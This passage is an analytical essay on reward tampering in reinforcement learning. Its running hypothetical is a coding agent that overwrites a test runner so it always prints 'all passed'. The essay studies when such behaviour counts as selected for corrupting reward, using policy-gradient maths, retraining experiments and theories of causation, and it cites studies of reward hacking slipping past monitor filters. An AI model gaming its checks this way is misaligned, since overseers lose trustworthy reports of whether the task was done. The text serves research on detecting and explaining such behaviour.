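# When corrupted and ordinary reward reinforce the same behavior: overdetermination and the function of learned behavior

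## What does it mean to say that a behavior was selected because it corrupts reward?

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts in an environment, a separate process scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the system so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. This works as intended only when the reward reflects how well the system does the task. Sometimes a behavior raises the reward by interfering with the process that computes it, and training then strengthens that behavior just as it strengthens good work.

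Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, is trained to write a function that passes a set of tests. A separate program, the test runner, executes the tests and prints the result. The training process gives a reward of 1 if the runner prints "all passed" and 0 otherwise. The agent has write access to the runner, and in some attempts it replaces the runner with a short script that prints "all passed" whatever the function does. The function in those attempts is often wrong, but sometimes it is correct and would have passed the original runner too. After training, the agent overwrites the runner most of the time, and its developers want to know what training selected that behavior for.

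### How reward changes a policy

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and its return is the total reward received during it. For the coding agent, an episode is one attempt at a programming problem, and the return is the reward determined by the final verdict.

Many training methods belong to the policy-gradient family. The idea, as OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* gives it in the company's teaching material, is to make an action more probable when a high return follows it and less probable when a low one does. The algorithm lets the current policy run for a batch of episodes, uses the results to compute a small change to the policy's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the neural network), and then collects a fresh batch with the altered policy. In symbols, the change follows the direction

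$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\,\bigl(R_i - b(s_{i,t})\bigr)$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes in the batch, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$. The gradient term is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that action more probable. The bracket sets how far to move, and whether forwards or backwards.

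The term $b$ is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average return that the current policy gets from that situation. OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization* explains that subtracting it reduces the noise without altering the expected change. It also fits the intuition that an outcome that matches expectation should not change the policy. Suppose that early in training the coding agent solves 30% of its problems, and take 0.3 as the baseline throughout. An episode that returns 1 then gives its actions a weight of +0.7, and an episode that returns 0 gives them −0.3.

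The formula uses the size of the return but not its source, so a return of 1 has the same effect whether it came from an intact runner or a rewritten one. The formula also doesn't separate the actions within an episode by merit. The simplest version weights every action by the whole episode's return. A common refinement credits an action only with reward that arrives after it, but that makes no difference to the coding agent, whose only reward arrives at the end. The lines of code and the command that overwrote the runner get the same +0.7. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* course notes point out that one reward may go to many unrelated earlier actions. Over enough episodes this accidental credit tends to cancel, because the alternatives to an irrelevant action do just as well, but it may not cancel completely in a finite training run.

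### Corrupted reward and tampering

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to another, and a reward function. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, added one more component, a corruption function. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, which reflects what the designers want. What the agent receives is the observed reward

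$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

where $C_s$ is the corruption function for that state. Where $C_s$ returns every number unchanged, the state is not corrupt. One of their examples is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, $C_s$ turns any true reward into 1, the maximum, and a robot that learns from observed reward will learn to stand there.

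This definition is broad enough to also cover a boat-racing agent that circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets and getting a high score while losing every race. The game was working properly, but its score was a poor proxy for winning.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) defined a narrower category, reward tampering, as inappropriate influence by the agent on the reward process itself. This excludes gaming a reward function that is working as written. They define "inappropriate" in terms of the user's assumptions. Users expect the implemented reward function to match the intended one if certain conditions hold, typically that the agent doesn't interfere with the function's source code or the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with the reward function when it influences the function by violating one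 of these conditions. It can also leave the function intact and tamper with its input, which is its information about the state of the world.

An agent that overwrites the test runner is clearly tampering with the reward function. If it instead looks up the expected outputs and hard-codes them into its answer, the runner still works and the tests do pass, so the agent has not tampered with the reward function. Alex Turner, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout, makes the same distinction. He classes hard-coding test answers as specification gaming, and rewriting one's own reward function to print the largest possible number as tampering.

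"Corrupted reward" can be used narrowly to mean reward received because the behavior interfered with the process that measures or delivers reward. Ordinary reward is reward received for doing the intended task, as an intact reward process would have given it.

A gap between observed and true reward is the natural sign of corruption, but corruption can occur without one. When the coding agent writes an incorrect function and overwrites the runner, the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. When the function is correct, both rewards are 1, but the runner is just as broken because its corruption function still maps every true reward to 1. An episode is overdetermined if the agent corrupts the reward process but would also have earned the reward without doing so.

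### Tampering without a concept of reward

The obvious questions about the overwritten runner are whether the agent was trying to get the reward and whether it knew that the script would fool the grader.

The policy-gradient update raises the probability of actions that came before high return, whether or not anything inside the policy represents reward or the grader. This is especially clear in Monte Carlo control, a learning method that *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes. The system follows a fixed policy many times, averages the total reward that followed each action in each state, and then shifts towards the actions with higher averages. It never has to represent which states its actions lead to. With this algorithm, the household robot will learn to go into the shower while storing only a table of these averages, with high values for the actions that take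 it there.

Everitt and Hutter's paper is compatible with this. It defines an instrumental goal in purely causal terms, as an event that the agent can bring about and that in turn raises the agent's observed reward. The paper leaves open what sort of agent could exploit such an opportunity, and allows that advanced causal reasoning may not be necessary. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) describes the same thing as reward chiseling "cognitive grooves" into an agent, though what those grooves represent is a separate question.

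Language models have read about reinforcement learning before anyone trains them with it. A system that already has the concept of reward can have thoughts about reward, and training can strengthen those thoughts. TurnTrout now considers it a mistake that his earlier reasoning overlooked this. The coding agent might therefore be trying to fool the grader, but different motives can produce identical behavior, and TurnTrout knows of no reliable test for telling them apart. Even if the agent writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it could be speaking loosely about doing well, imitating how AIs talk in its training text, or describing reward as a step towards some other aim or as the aim itself. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more broadly that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

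The argument here doesn't depend on that last position, which is a strong one. It requires only that a policy can tamper without representing reward, so that an account of tampering in terms of intention will miss some cases, and that intention is hard to establish in the rest. It is better to ask which effects of overwriting, in which past episodes, led training to make overwriting common. Training records are directly relevant to that question, whatever the agent had in mind.

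### Functions that come from selection

Biologists ask questions of this form about traits that nobody intended, such as why zebras have stripes. The leading hypothesis, which the philosopher of biology Justin Garson uses as his example, is that tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces. On this hypothesis, stripes are common among zebras today because striped zebras were bitten less and left more offspring than plain ones. The function of the stripes is therefore to deter flies.

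This is the selected-effects theory of function, which Butlin describes as a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology. It says that a trait's function is the effect for which past selection kept it. On this theory, function depends on history, so a particular zebra's stripes can have the function of deterring flies even if they never deter one. This makes it possible for a trait to malfunction. The theory also separates functions from side effects. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but the noise is a side effect because selection kept hearts only for the pumping.

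Two of Garson's qualifications also apply to machine learning. First, the selected effect is only part of the causal explanation of the trait. Second, on his view, it explains why stripes occur at a certain frequency among zebras, but not why a particular zebra has them. Similarly, the function of overwriting would help explain why the trained agent overwrites runners so often, but not what triggered the behavior on a particular occasion.

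Whether learning counts as selection depends on whether selection requires reproduction, since behaviors don't literally reproduce as zebras do. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), Garson argues that reproduction isn't needed, and that it is enough for one thing to last longer than its rivals because of what it does. For example, an infant learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a soft one. The piercing cry persists and the soft one drops away, without either being copied, and getting the father's attention becomes the piercing cry's function.

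Butlin applies this reasoning to artificial systems. On his account, a process that creates functions must include an entity whose features can persist or change, an environment, inputs from the environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features persist. For the coding agent, the features are dispositions held in the network's parameters, the environment is the file system and the runner, the inputs are problems and file contents, the outputs are edits and commands, and the feedback is the reward. When training stabilizes a feature, that feature's function is to produce the effect that caused training to stabilize it.

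Butlin grants that the analogy is imperfect, because natural selection works on a population of organisms and learning works on one system. The difference matters for Garson's version of the theory, which includes a population condition to avoid assigning functions too freely. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, for example, but nobody thinks that a rock's hardness has a function. In a 2024 revision, Garson therefore requires that the competitors affect one another's prospects through their use of a common resource. In a policy, probability is a plausible candidate for that resource. The probabilities of the actions in a given situation add up to one, so overwriting the runner can only become more probable at the expense of alternatives such as leaving it alone. Whether probability is a "resource" in Garson's sense is arguable, but the extension looks reasonably safe because he gives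 trial-and-error learning as an example of a process that creates functions.

The claim that training selected the coding agent's overwriting because it corrupts reward means that, in past episodes, overwriting made the runner print a verdict that did not depend on the code, that this verdict produced reward, and that the updates computed from that reward are why overwriting is now common. Versions of the theory differ over how large a role the effect must have played. Garson wrote in 2016 that the activity "contributed to" the trait's retention, and later that it "caused" it.

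### The removal test

Nobody can raise a second line of zebras for thousands of generations on a savannah without biting flies. A trained policy does allow something close to that. Developers can go back to the starting parameters, take the corrupted reward out of training, and run it again. This suggests a test, which one can put as a conditional:

Suppose a system is retrained from the same starting point, with the corrupted reward removed and the rest of the training setup unchanged. If it still acquires the behavior, then corrupting reward was not the behavior's selected-effect function.

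The removal test repeats training without the corrupted reward and checks whether the behavior still appears. The reward can be removed by deleting episodes or by re-scoring them, for example, and the choice can affect training in other ways. Because training involves chance, a careful experimenter would repeat the run several times. The test relies on counterfactual dependence, the idea that an effect depends on a cause if it would not have occurred without that cause. If the behavior still appears, it did not depend on corrupted reward, and the experimenter then infers that it was not selected for corrupting reward.

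In simple cases that move looks harmless. Suppose the coding agent's function is wrong every time it overwrites the runner, so that only corrupted reward reinforces overwriting. In the original run, each such episode returns 1 and carries a weight of +0.7, while an equally wrong function in front of an intact runner returns 0 and carries −0.3. Overwriting therefore has a large advantage and spreads. Suppose we then retrain the agent and give only the reward an intact runner would have given. A wrong function now returns 0 with or without overwriting, so overwriting has no advantage, and nothing makes this initially rare behavior common. Its disappearance fits the training history, which already suggested that corrupted reward made it spread.

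The test can also show that a behavior was not selected because it corrupts reward. Suppose the same agent starts every file with a comment describing its plan, a habit it had before reinforcement learning began. Many of those files appear in episodes with a rewritten runner, so someone reading the logs might suspect a connection. Retraining without corrupted reward leaves the comments in place, which removes the reason for suspicion. The test requires a training setup and enough money to run it twice, but no theory of what the agent wants and no way to read its thoughts.

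The coding agent described at the start is a harder case because it sometimes writes correct code as well. Suppose it overwrote the runner in 100 episodes of the original run, and its code was wrong in 60 of them and correct in 40. All 100 episodes received a reward of 1, and the weight on the overwriting command was +0.7 in each. If the developers retrain without the corrupted reward and overwriting becomes common again, then by the removal test, corrupting reward was never the function of overwriting. Yet in 60 episodes of the original run, overwriting was strengthened by reward that existed only because the runner was broken. In the other 40, the reward also came from the broken runner, although the original runner would have given the same reward. The second run is evidence that overwriting could have spread without corrupted reward. Applying the removal test means also concluding that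 corrupted reward did not spread it in the first run.

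## How can a behavior survive the removal of every corrupted episode?

The simplest answer is that ordinary reward was enough by itself. A probability can't rise above 1, so if one source of reward makes a behavior nearly certain, another can add little. If developers remove either source and retrain, the remaining one still produces the behavior almost as often. This can misleadingly suggest that the behavior never depended on the source they removed.

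### An illustration with two sources of reward

In a hypothetical example, the coding agent gets two kinds of assignment. In repair assignments, the agent must fix a broken test runner, so replacing the runner's files earns ordinary reward once a separate check confirms the repair. In programming assignments, the runner works but the agent can't solve the problem, and replacing the runner's files with a script that prints "all passed" earns corrupted reward. Replacing the runner's files, which we call behavior B, earns a reward of 1 in both kinds of assignment, while leaving them alone earns 0.

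The agent performs B with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

where $\theta$ is a single adjustable parameter. Training starts at $\theta=-2$, which gives $p=0.119$, so the agent tries B in about one attempt in eight. Because one parameter covers both kinds of assignment, whatever the agent learns in one carries over to the other. That is a strong assumption. An agent that told the assignments apart would in effect learn two behaviors, and removing corrupted reward would then eliminate the tampering and leave the repairs.

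For this policy, the gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ for B and $-p$ for the alternative. Averaged over the agent's two options, the policy-gradient rule therefore gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p\cdot 1\cdot(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot 0\cdot(-p) = p(1-p)$$

where $t$ is the amount of training, in units that absorb the learning rate. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the general rule for policies of this type: an action's parameter changes by the action's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. For B that is $p$ times $1-p$. Walton (2020), in *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems*, also treats the rule as a differential equation in continuous time.

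In terms of $\theta$, the right-hand side is $1/(2+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta})$. Rearranging and integrating gives

$$2\theta + e^{\theta} - e^{-\theta} = t + C$$

and the starting point fixes $C$ at −11.254. To find $p$ after a given amount of training, one puts in $t$, solves for $\theta$ numerically and converts.

Let each source supply 50 units of training, so that the original run has 100. Retraining from the same start with different sources present gives four results:

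| Reward present | Units of training | Final θ | Final p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and corrupted | 100 | 4.382 | 0.988 |
| Ordinary only | 50 | 3.461 | 0.970 |
| Corrupted only | 50 | 3.461 | 0.970 |
| Neither | 0 | −2.000 | 0.119 |

With neither source present every return is 0, so $\theta$ never moves.

Removing corrupted reward reduces B by only 0.018. A developer would say B survived, and by the removal test, corrupting reward was not B's function. But removing ordinary reward also reduces B by 0.018, so by the same test, earning ordinary reward wasn't B's function either. Yet nothing else in the example rewards B, and removing both sources reduces it by 0.868. The two single removals add up to only 0.036 of that. The other 0.832 appears only when both sources are removed, which is why methods for dividing credit, such as Shapley values, use all four results (both sources present,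 each one alone, and neither).

The size of the removal effect also depends on the scale used to measure it. Near the ceiling, a small change in probability can be a large change in odds. The agent performs B 80 times for each time it leaves the files alone when both sources are present, and 32 times when only one is. Measured by how often the agent refrains, the change is from 1.2% to 3.0%.

Training length matters even more. With 10 units from each source instead of 50, $p$ would end at 0.846 with both sources and 0.423 with either one alone, so removing corrupted reward would halve the behavior. The rewards and the learning rule are the same in both cases, but a developer would conclude from the short experiment that B depended on corrupted reward and from the long one that it didn't.

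### Three histories with the same results

In this example only the total amount of training affects $\theta$, so the 100 units can come in any order. The developers might interleave the two kinds of assignment. They might instead give the agent all the programming assignments first, so that corrupted reward comes before ordinary reward, or start with all the repairs. Each history ends at $p=0.988$, and each gives the same four retraining results. What differs is how much of the rise from 0.119 took place under each source:

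| History | Rise in p from corrupted reward | Rise in p from ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved | 0.434 | 0.434 |
| Corrupted reward first | 0.850 | 0.018 |
| Ordinary reward first | 0.018 | 0.850 |

When corrupted reward comes first, it raises $p$ from 0.119 to 0.970, about 98% of the total rise, and ordinary reward adds the last 0.018. When the order is reversed, ordinary reward produces 98% of the rise, because the agent already performs B in 97% of its attempts before its first programming assignment. When the two are finely interleaved, each produces half of the rise.

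The split is less extreme in $\theta$. The source that comes first moves $\theta$ by 5.46 out of a total of 6.38, or 86%, and the later one moves it by 0.92. The percentages differ because a given movement in $\theta$ changes $p$ very little when $p$ is near 1. Either measure is defensible, since $p$ is how often the agent performs B and $\theta$ is what the updates directly changed. The source that came first produced most of the change in both.

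A selected-effect function depends on what happened in the original run. Even by running all four versions of the retraining, a developer could not tell these three very different original runs apart. A log of $p$ during the original run would distinguish them. It is less clear whether the log would also settle what caused B, because theories of causation disagree about causes that had a backup.

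In real networks, however, the order of training can affect the final policy, and a policy that changes early will generate different episodes later. The removal results for the three histories would then differ somewhat, but a difference of a percentage point or two would be hard to detect.

### Saturation

The later source has so little effect because of saturation, the shrinking of updates as $p$ approaches 1. The factor $p(1-p)$ starts at 0.105, peaks at 0.25 when $p=0.5$, and falls to 0.030 by $p=0.970$, where the same reward moves $\theta$ about an eighth as far as it did at the peak. Raising $p$ from 0.119 to 0.5 takes 11 units of training, and reaching 0.9 takes another 13. Reaching 0.99 would take a further 95.

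This slow finish is a general property of the learning rule. Mei and colleagues prove that, for policies of this type, the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best available one shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and that this rate cannot be improved except by constant factors. Walton obtains the same upper bound in continuous time. In the illustration, the gap is $1-p$, which falls from 0.030 after 50 units to 0.012 after 100.

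Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, studied how saturation does harm when a policy has settled on a bad action, for instance because the environment changed after training had converged. Near saturation, both the average update and its random variation almost vanish, so the policy can take a very large number of updates to escape. This is a good reason for the removal test to restart from the initial parameters. If the developers instead continued training the finished agent with both sources removed, $\theta$ would stay at 4.382 and B at 0.988, and this persistence would not show what had made B common.

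Saturation is more abrupt in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that many developers use to train language models. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the method from the ordinary policy-gradient rule. If every response in a group gets the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every weight is 0 and the group gives no update. *ExTra* (2026) proves the same result, except that any separate penalty for drifting away from a reference model still applies.

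When rewards are 1 or 0 and a group contains $G$ independent responses, the chance that they all score alike is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

as Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, point out. Applied to the illustration with groups of four, the formula gives 12.5% at $p=0.5$ and 88% at $p=0.970$. So if ordinary reward arrives after corrupted reward has done its 50 units, nearly nine groups in ten consist entirely of successes. Every response in them receives the full reward of 1 and has no effect on the policy. Larger groups help, but with sixteen responses the figure at 0.970 is still 61%.

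Counting rewarded episodes can therefore be a poor way to judge how much a source of reward contributed. In the earlier coding agent example, the baseline was fixed at 0.3, so each rewarded episode had a weight of +0.7. If the baseline instead tracks the agent's average reward, a success at $p=0.970$ has a weight of only +0.03.

Uniform groups are common in practice. Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of four answers while training a language model on grade-school mathematics. All four answers received the same score in 69% of the groups, mostly because all were wrong, but in 14.5% of the 800 groups all four were correct. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* points out that the learning signal is strongest when the success rate is one half.

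Some methods weaken the effect. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of prompts with only correct answers keeps rising during training, so it samples extra prompts and discards those whose answers all get the same score. Under this scheme, a source of reward that arrived late would have more influence per update than in the illustration, but training would require generating many more responses. Nie and colleagues instead give each success +1 and each failure −1, regardless of the rest of the group, so every group produces an update. In the illustration, this would double the expected change to $2p(1-p)$, which still goes to zero as $p$ approaches 1.

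### Rival explanations of survival

A fall from 0.988 to 0.970 fits the hypothesis that either source was enough alone. It also fits several others, including the hypothesis favored by the removal test, that corrupted reward had no effect. That could be true even if the agent collected plenty of corrupted reward. Suppose leaving the runner alone would also have earned 1 in the programming assignments. B would then have no advantage there, so the expected update would be zero and ordinary reward would have caused the whole increase in B. Training on corrupted reward alone would leave B at 0.119.

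Another possibility is that B was already common before reinforcement learning began, perhaps because the model learned it from its training text or from supervised examples. B would then persist even if neither corrupted nor ordinary reward reinforced it. Developers can check this easily by measuring how often the starting policy performs B.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports a partial case. Nautiyal taught a small language model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", using ten supervised examples and then reinforcement learning with a bonus for responses that contained the answer. In an earlier version of the setup, retraining without the bonus episodes reduced the behavior in each of three runs, by 0.15 to 0.35. In one of those runs, the retrained model still gave the answer on about 65% of test prompts, which Nautiyal attributes to the supervised examples.

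Nautiyal also removed an equal number of randomly chosen episodes, and this changed nothing, so the bonus episodes had made a specific contribution. In the illustration, by contrast, removing half of all training at random would have the same effect as removing all the corrupted reward. It leaves 25 units from each source, and $p$ ends at 0.970 in both cases. The results match because the two sources are interchangeable, so the match would not show that corrupted reward had no effect.

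Removal may also be incomplete. Suppose ordinary reward had no effect on B and the developers' filter missed half of the corrupted training. The remaining 25 units would still raise B to 0.904, because most of the increase happens early in training. If the filter missed only a fifth, B would reach 0.423.

Leaks of this kind can be hard to see. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) screened out every response that met their definition of a reward hack. Hacking still emerged in four of ten runs, because the definition didn't cover responses that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem. Traces of hacking can remain even if the filter labels every outcome correctly. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Ariana Azarbal and her coauthors found that training on perfectly labeled outcomes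 can still increase reward hacking. In their filtered data, half of the model's written reasoning mentioned a test case, and about a third stated an intention to pass the tests.

Finally, B may survive by luck. Ordinary reward might usually be too weak to establish B, but happen to succeed in the one run the developers did. Repeating the run would then give high values in some runs and low values in others.

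The table lists each explanation's predictions. Those for earlier training are based on B starting at 0.95 and both sources then reinforcing it. Those for incomplete removal are based on the filter that misses half of the corrupted episodes.

| Explanation | Both sources | Ordinary only | Corrupted only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | 0.988 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.119 |
| Corrupted reward did nothing | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
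| B was common before training | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.950 |
| Removal was incomplete | 0.970 | 0.904 | 0.970 | 0.904 |
| Luck | high | high in some runs, low in others | high | low |

The removal test compares only the "both sources" and "ordinary only" columns, and, luck aside, every explanation predicts a high value in both. Training on corrupted reward alone separates the hypothesis that either source was enough from the hypothesis that corrupted reward did nothing. If the behavior appears after training with neither source, either it was there from the start or the filter leaked. Measuring the starting policy distinguishes these two cases, because the behavior would already be common only if it came from earlier training.

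The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary between runs. One method that Nie and colleagues tested gave final accuracies between 64.6% and 90.1% across seven random seeds. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings ended with the behavior on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts, a standard deviation of 0.3. With that much variation, an experimenter would need more than 4,000 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.018. Three values are too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably, and runs close to the ceiling would probably vary less. But a handful of runs should be enough to detect the difference between 0.970 and 0.119, which determines whether corrupted reward could have established B by itself.

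## What do theories of causation say about causes that were not needed?

The removal test assumes that a cause must make a difference. Most theories of causation reject this assumption because it gives odd answers whenever an effect has a backup cause. They replace it with different conditions, so they have different implications for the three training histories, in which corrupted reward came first, ordinary reward came first, or the two alternated.

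Each theory must be applied to a definite effect. Here, B counts as common if the agent performs it in at least 90% of its attempts. Reaching that level from the starting policy takes 24.5 units of training, and each source supplied 50, about twice that amount. The question for each theory is whether corrupted reward caused B to be common at the end of the original run.

### Simple dependence

On the simplest counterfactual analysis, c caused e if both happened and e would not have happened without c. Lawyers call this the but-for test. To apply it, one normally keeps the past the same until just before c, makes a small local change that removes c, and lets events unfold under the actual laws of nature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains. Retraining from the same starting parameters without c is a fair practical equivalent.

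On this analysis, neither corrupted reward nor ordinary reward caused B to be common in any of the three histories. The two together did, since B stays at 0.119 when both are absent. A pair can be a cause even if neither member is, but this result is hard to accept for the history in which corrupted reward came first, because B rose from 0.119 to 0.970 before the agent received any ordinary reward.

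Allowing for chance doesn't help. David Lewis, the philosopher who did most to develop the counterfactual approach, proposed that e also depends on c if the chance of e would have been much lower without c. If e is one particular overwriting by the finished agent, its chance without corrupted reward would have been 0.970 instead of 0.988, which is not much lower.

### Lewis's chains

Lewis's 1973 theory treats dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary. The standard example has two assassins aiming at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and her partner, seeing her pull the trigger, doesn't fire. Her shot clearly caused the death, but the death did not depend on it, because her partner would have fired if she hadn't. This is called preemption, in which one cause produces an effect and so prevents another cause that would have produced it from doing so.

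Lewis solved this by defining a causal chain as a series of events in which each depends on the one before. On his account, c causes e if a chain leads from c to e. The bullet's flight depends on the assassin's aiming and firing. The death depends on the bullet's flight, because by then her partner has already stood down. No chain leads from the partner's aiming to the death.

An episode in which the coding agent writes correct code but also overwrites the runner has the same structure. The false script prints "all passed", and the original runner, which would have printed the same thing, never runs. Once the script has replaced the runner, the reward depends on the script. Within the episode, the overwriting therefore preempts the correct code as a cause of the reward, though it is natural to call such an episode overdetermined.

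Now suppose that both assassins fire at the same moment, both bullets strike, and either would have killed the victim. In this case, called symmetric overdetermination, each bullet is in flight while the other is, so the death never depends on either one, and neither shot is a cause on Lewis's definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis did not count this against his theory because he thought people have no clear judgment about such cases, which makes them poor tests. Dyrkolbotn (2017), however, takes it as common ground in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that two people who each give a victim a lethal dose of poison both cause his death.

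### A chain through the policy's states

For training, the natural links in a chain are the policy's successive states. In the history where corrupted reward came first, B is common at 50 units because of corrupted reward; without it, $p$ would still be 0.119. But the chain of dependence fails at the next link, because B's being common at the end does not depend on its being common at 50 units. If the policy had been reset to its starting parameters at that point, the remaining 50 units of ordinary reward would have raised $p$ to 0.970.

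Shorter links hold, however, because rebuilding the behavior after a reset takes 24.5 units. If the reset happens at 50 units, $p$ is only 0.846 at 70, so B's being common at 70 depends on its being common at 50. In the same way, its being common at 90 depends on its being common at 70. The final link, from 90 to 100, also holds, since $p$ is only 0.423 ten units after a reset. Lewis requires only that some chain of such links exists, so on his theory corrupted reward caused B to be common, although B would have been common without it.

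Lewis's theory handles this case better than it handles a well-known case of late preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Collins, Hall and Paul explain in *Counterfactuals and Causation* that a chain of dependence is impossible in cases like this because, at every point in the flight of Suzy's rock, Billy's rock is also on its way and would shatter the bottle. In the policy case, the time it takes to rebuild a policy provides the links for such a chain.

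The chain has two weaknesses. The first is that whether a link holds can depend on what replaces the state we suppose absent. If we replace $p$ at 70 units with 0.89 instead of the starting value, ordinary reward brings it back to 0.9 in little more than one unit, and the link fails. Lewis held that we should imagine an event "completely and cleanly excised from history" rather than look for its nearest alternative. For a trained policy, it seems reasonable to interpret this as resetting the parameters. Collins and colleagues object that for most events nobody knows what clean excision would involve.

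The other weakness is that chains can link events that don't seem to be cause and effect. Suppose someone throws potassium salts into a fire, which turns the flame purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts caused the purple flame and the purple flame caused the ignition, but it seems wrong to say that the salts caused the ignition. Ordinary reward can form a chain like this in the history where it came second. It helped to fix the exact value of $\theta$ at 70 units, and whether B is common at 90 units depends on the policy having been in that state rather than its starting state. If exact states can serve as links, ordinary reward is also a cause.

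The philosopher L. A. Paul's answer to the potassium case is that the salts affected the flame's color, while a different aspect of the flame did the igniting. This rules out the chain from ordinary reward, which affected only how far above 0.970 the policy went. Cei Maslen's answer is that neighboring links must compare the same alternatives. This is a bigger problem for Lewis's theory, because the chain from corrupted reward fails that requirement too. Without the state at 50 units, $p$ at 70 would have been 0.846, but the next link uses 0.119 as the alternative. From 0.846, another 20 units would have raised $p$ to 0.958. So Lewis's theory gives a plausible verdict here, but it relies on a permissive rule about chains that some philosophers reject for independent reasons.

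In the alternating history, both sources pass Lewis's test even though they overdetermine the final result. After 30 units of training, 15 from each source, $p$ is 0.93. With only one source it would have been 0.71. How common B is at that early stage therefore depends on both corrupted and ordinary reward, and a chain of short steps, each depending on the one before, connects that stage to the final result.

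### Wright's test

Courts face the same problem when two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough. Under the but-for test, neither person caused the damage. The legal scholar Richard Wright defends the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which counts both fires as causes. As he states it in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001), a condition contributed to a result if some set of actual conditions was enough to bring the result about and would not have been enough without that condition.

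Each of the merged fires passes the test. Either fire, together with oxygen, fuel and a standing house, was enough to destroy the house, and those conditions without the fire were not. If one fire burns the house down before the other arrives, only the earlier fire passes, because a fire must reach the house while there is something left to burn.

Where corrupted reward came first, B passed the 90% mark after 24.5 units, all of them corrupted. That reward, the starting policy and the learning rule were together enough to make B common, but the policy and the rule would not have been enough without the reward. When ordinary reward arrived, the policy already performed B in 97% of attempts. Ordinary reward therefore resembles the late fire, since it came too late to make B common. Where the sources alternated, B passed the mark after about 12 units of each. Both sources contributed, because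 the two amounts were enough together but neither was enough alone.

For Wright, conditions that guarantee a result don't necessarily cause it, because every step by which they bring it about must actually take place. This answers the objection that the starting policy plus 50 units of ordinary reward also guarantees a common B at the end of every history. In the history where ordinary reward came late, it never raised a rare B to a common one. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, identifies the distinction between conditions that causally suffice for a result and conditions from which it merely follows as central to Wright's defense of the test.

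Wright's test also applies to single episodes. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case of 1904, 26 mill owners released waste into a creek, and the stench made a property downstream useless. Each owner's share was trivial, and no single discharge was necessary or sufficient for the injury. Wright supposes that some number N of the discharges was enough, with N much greater than one but less than 26. Any discharge together with N − 1 others is then enough to cause the injury, but those others alone are not, so each discharge contributed.

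A policy update has this form because the algorithm adds up the contributions of a batch of episodes before it changes any parameter. In a long run, B would still become common if one rewarded episode were removed, and that episode alone would not be enough to make B common. A single episode will therefore nearly always fail the but-for test, but it would be absurd to conclude that no episode contributed.

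Contributions of unequal size are more contentious. Dyrkolbotn imagines that Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose of poison and Jane gives him half of one. He argues that on Wright's test Jane contributed nothing, since any set that is enough to kill Bob must include Julie's dose, which is enough on its own. But Wright considers a very similar case and avoids this result by dividing the larger contribution. Suppose 15 discharges are enough to cause the harm, and one mill releases 15 while another releases 11. The 11 are necessary to a set that contains them and only four of the other mill's discharges.

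Reward is easy to divide in this way. If training mixed 50 units of corrupted reward with 10 of ordinary reward, the 10 ordinary units would be necessary to a set that also contained 14.5 of the corrupted units. Division is harder to justify for something that comes as a single unit, such as a pill, and Dyrkolbotn's objection still applies there.

### Halpern and Pearl's definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes with structural equations. Each variable in a model has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables, and an intervention replaces one of those equations with a chosen value. They have published several versions. The most recent one, Halpern's modified definition, as Dyrkolbotn presents it, has three conditions for a set of variables $X$ to be a cause of an outcome $\varphi$:

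1. The outcome actually occurred.
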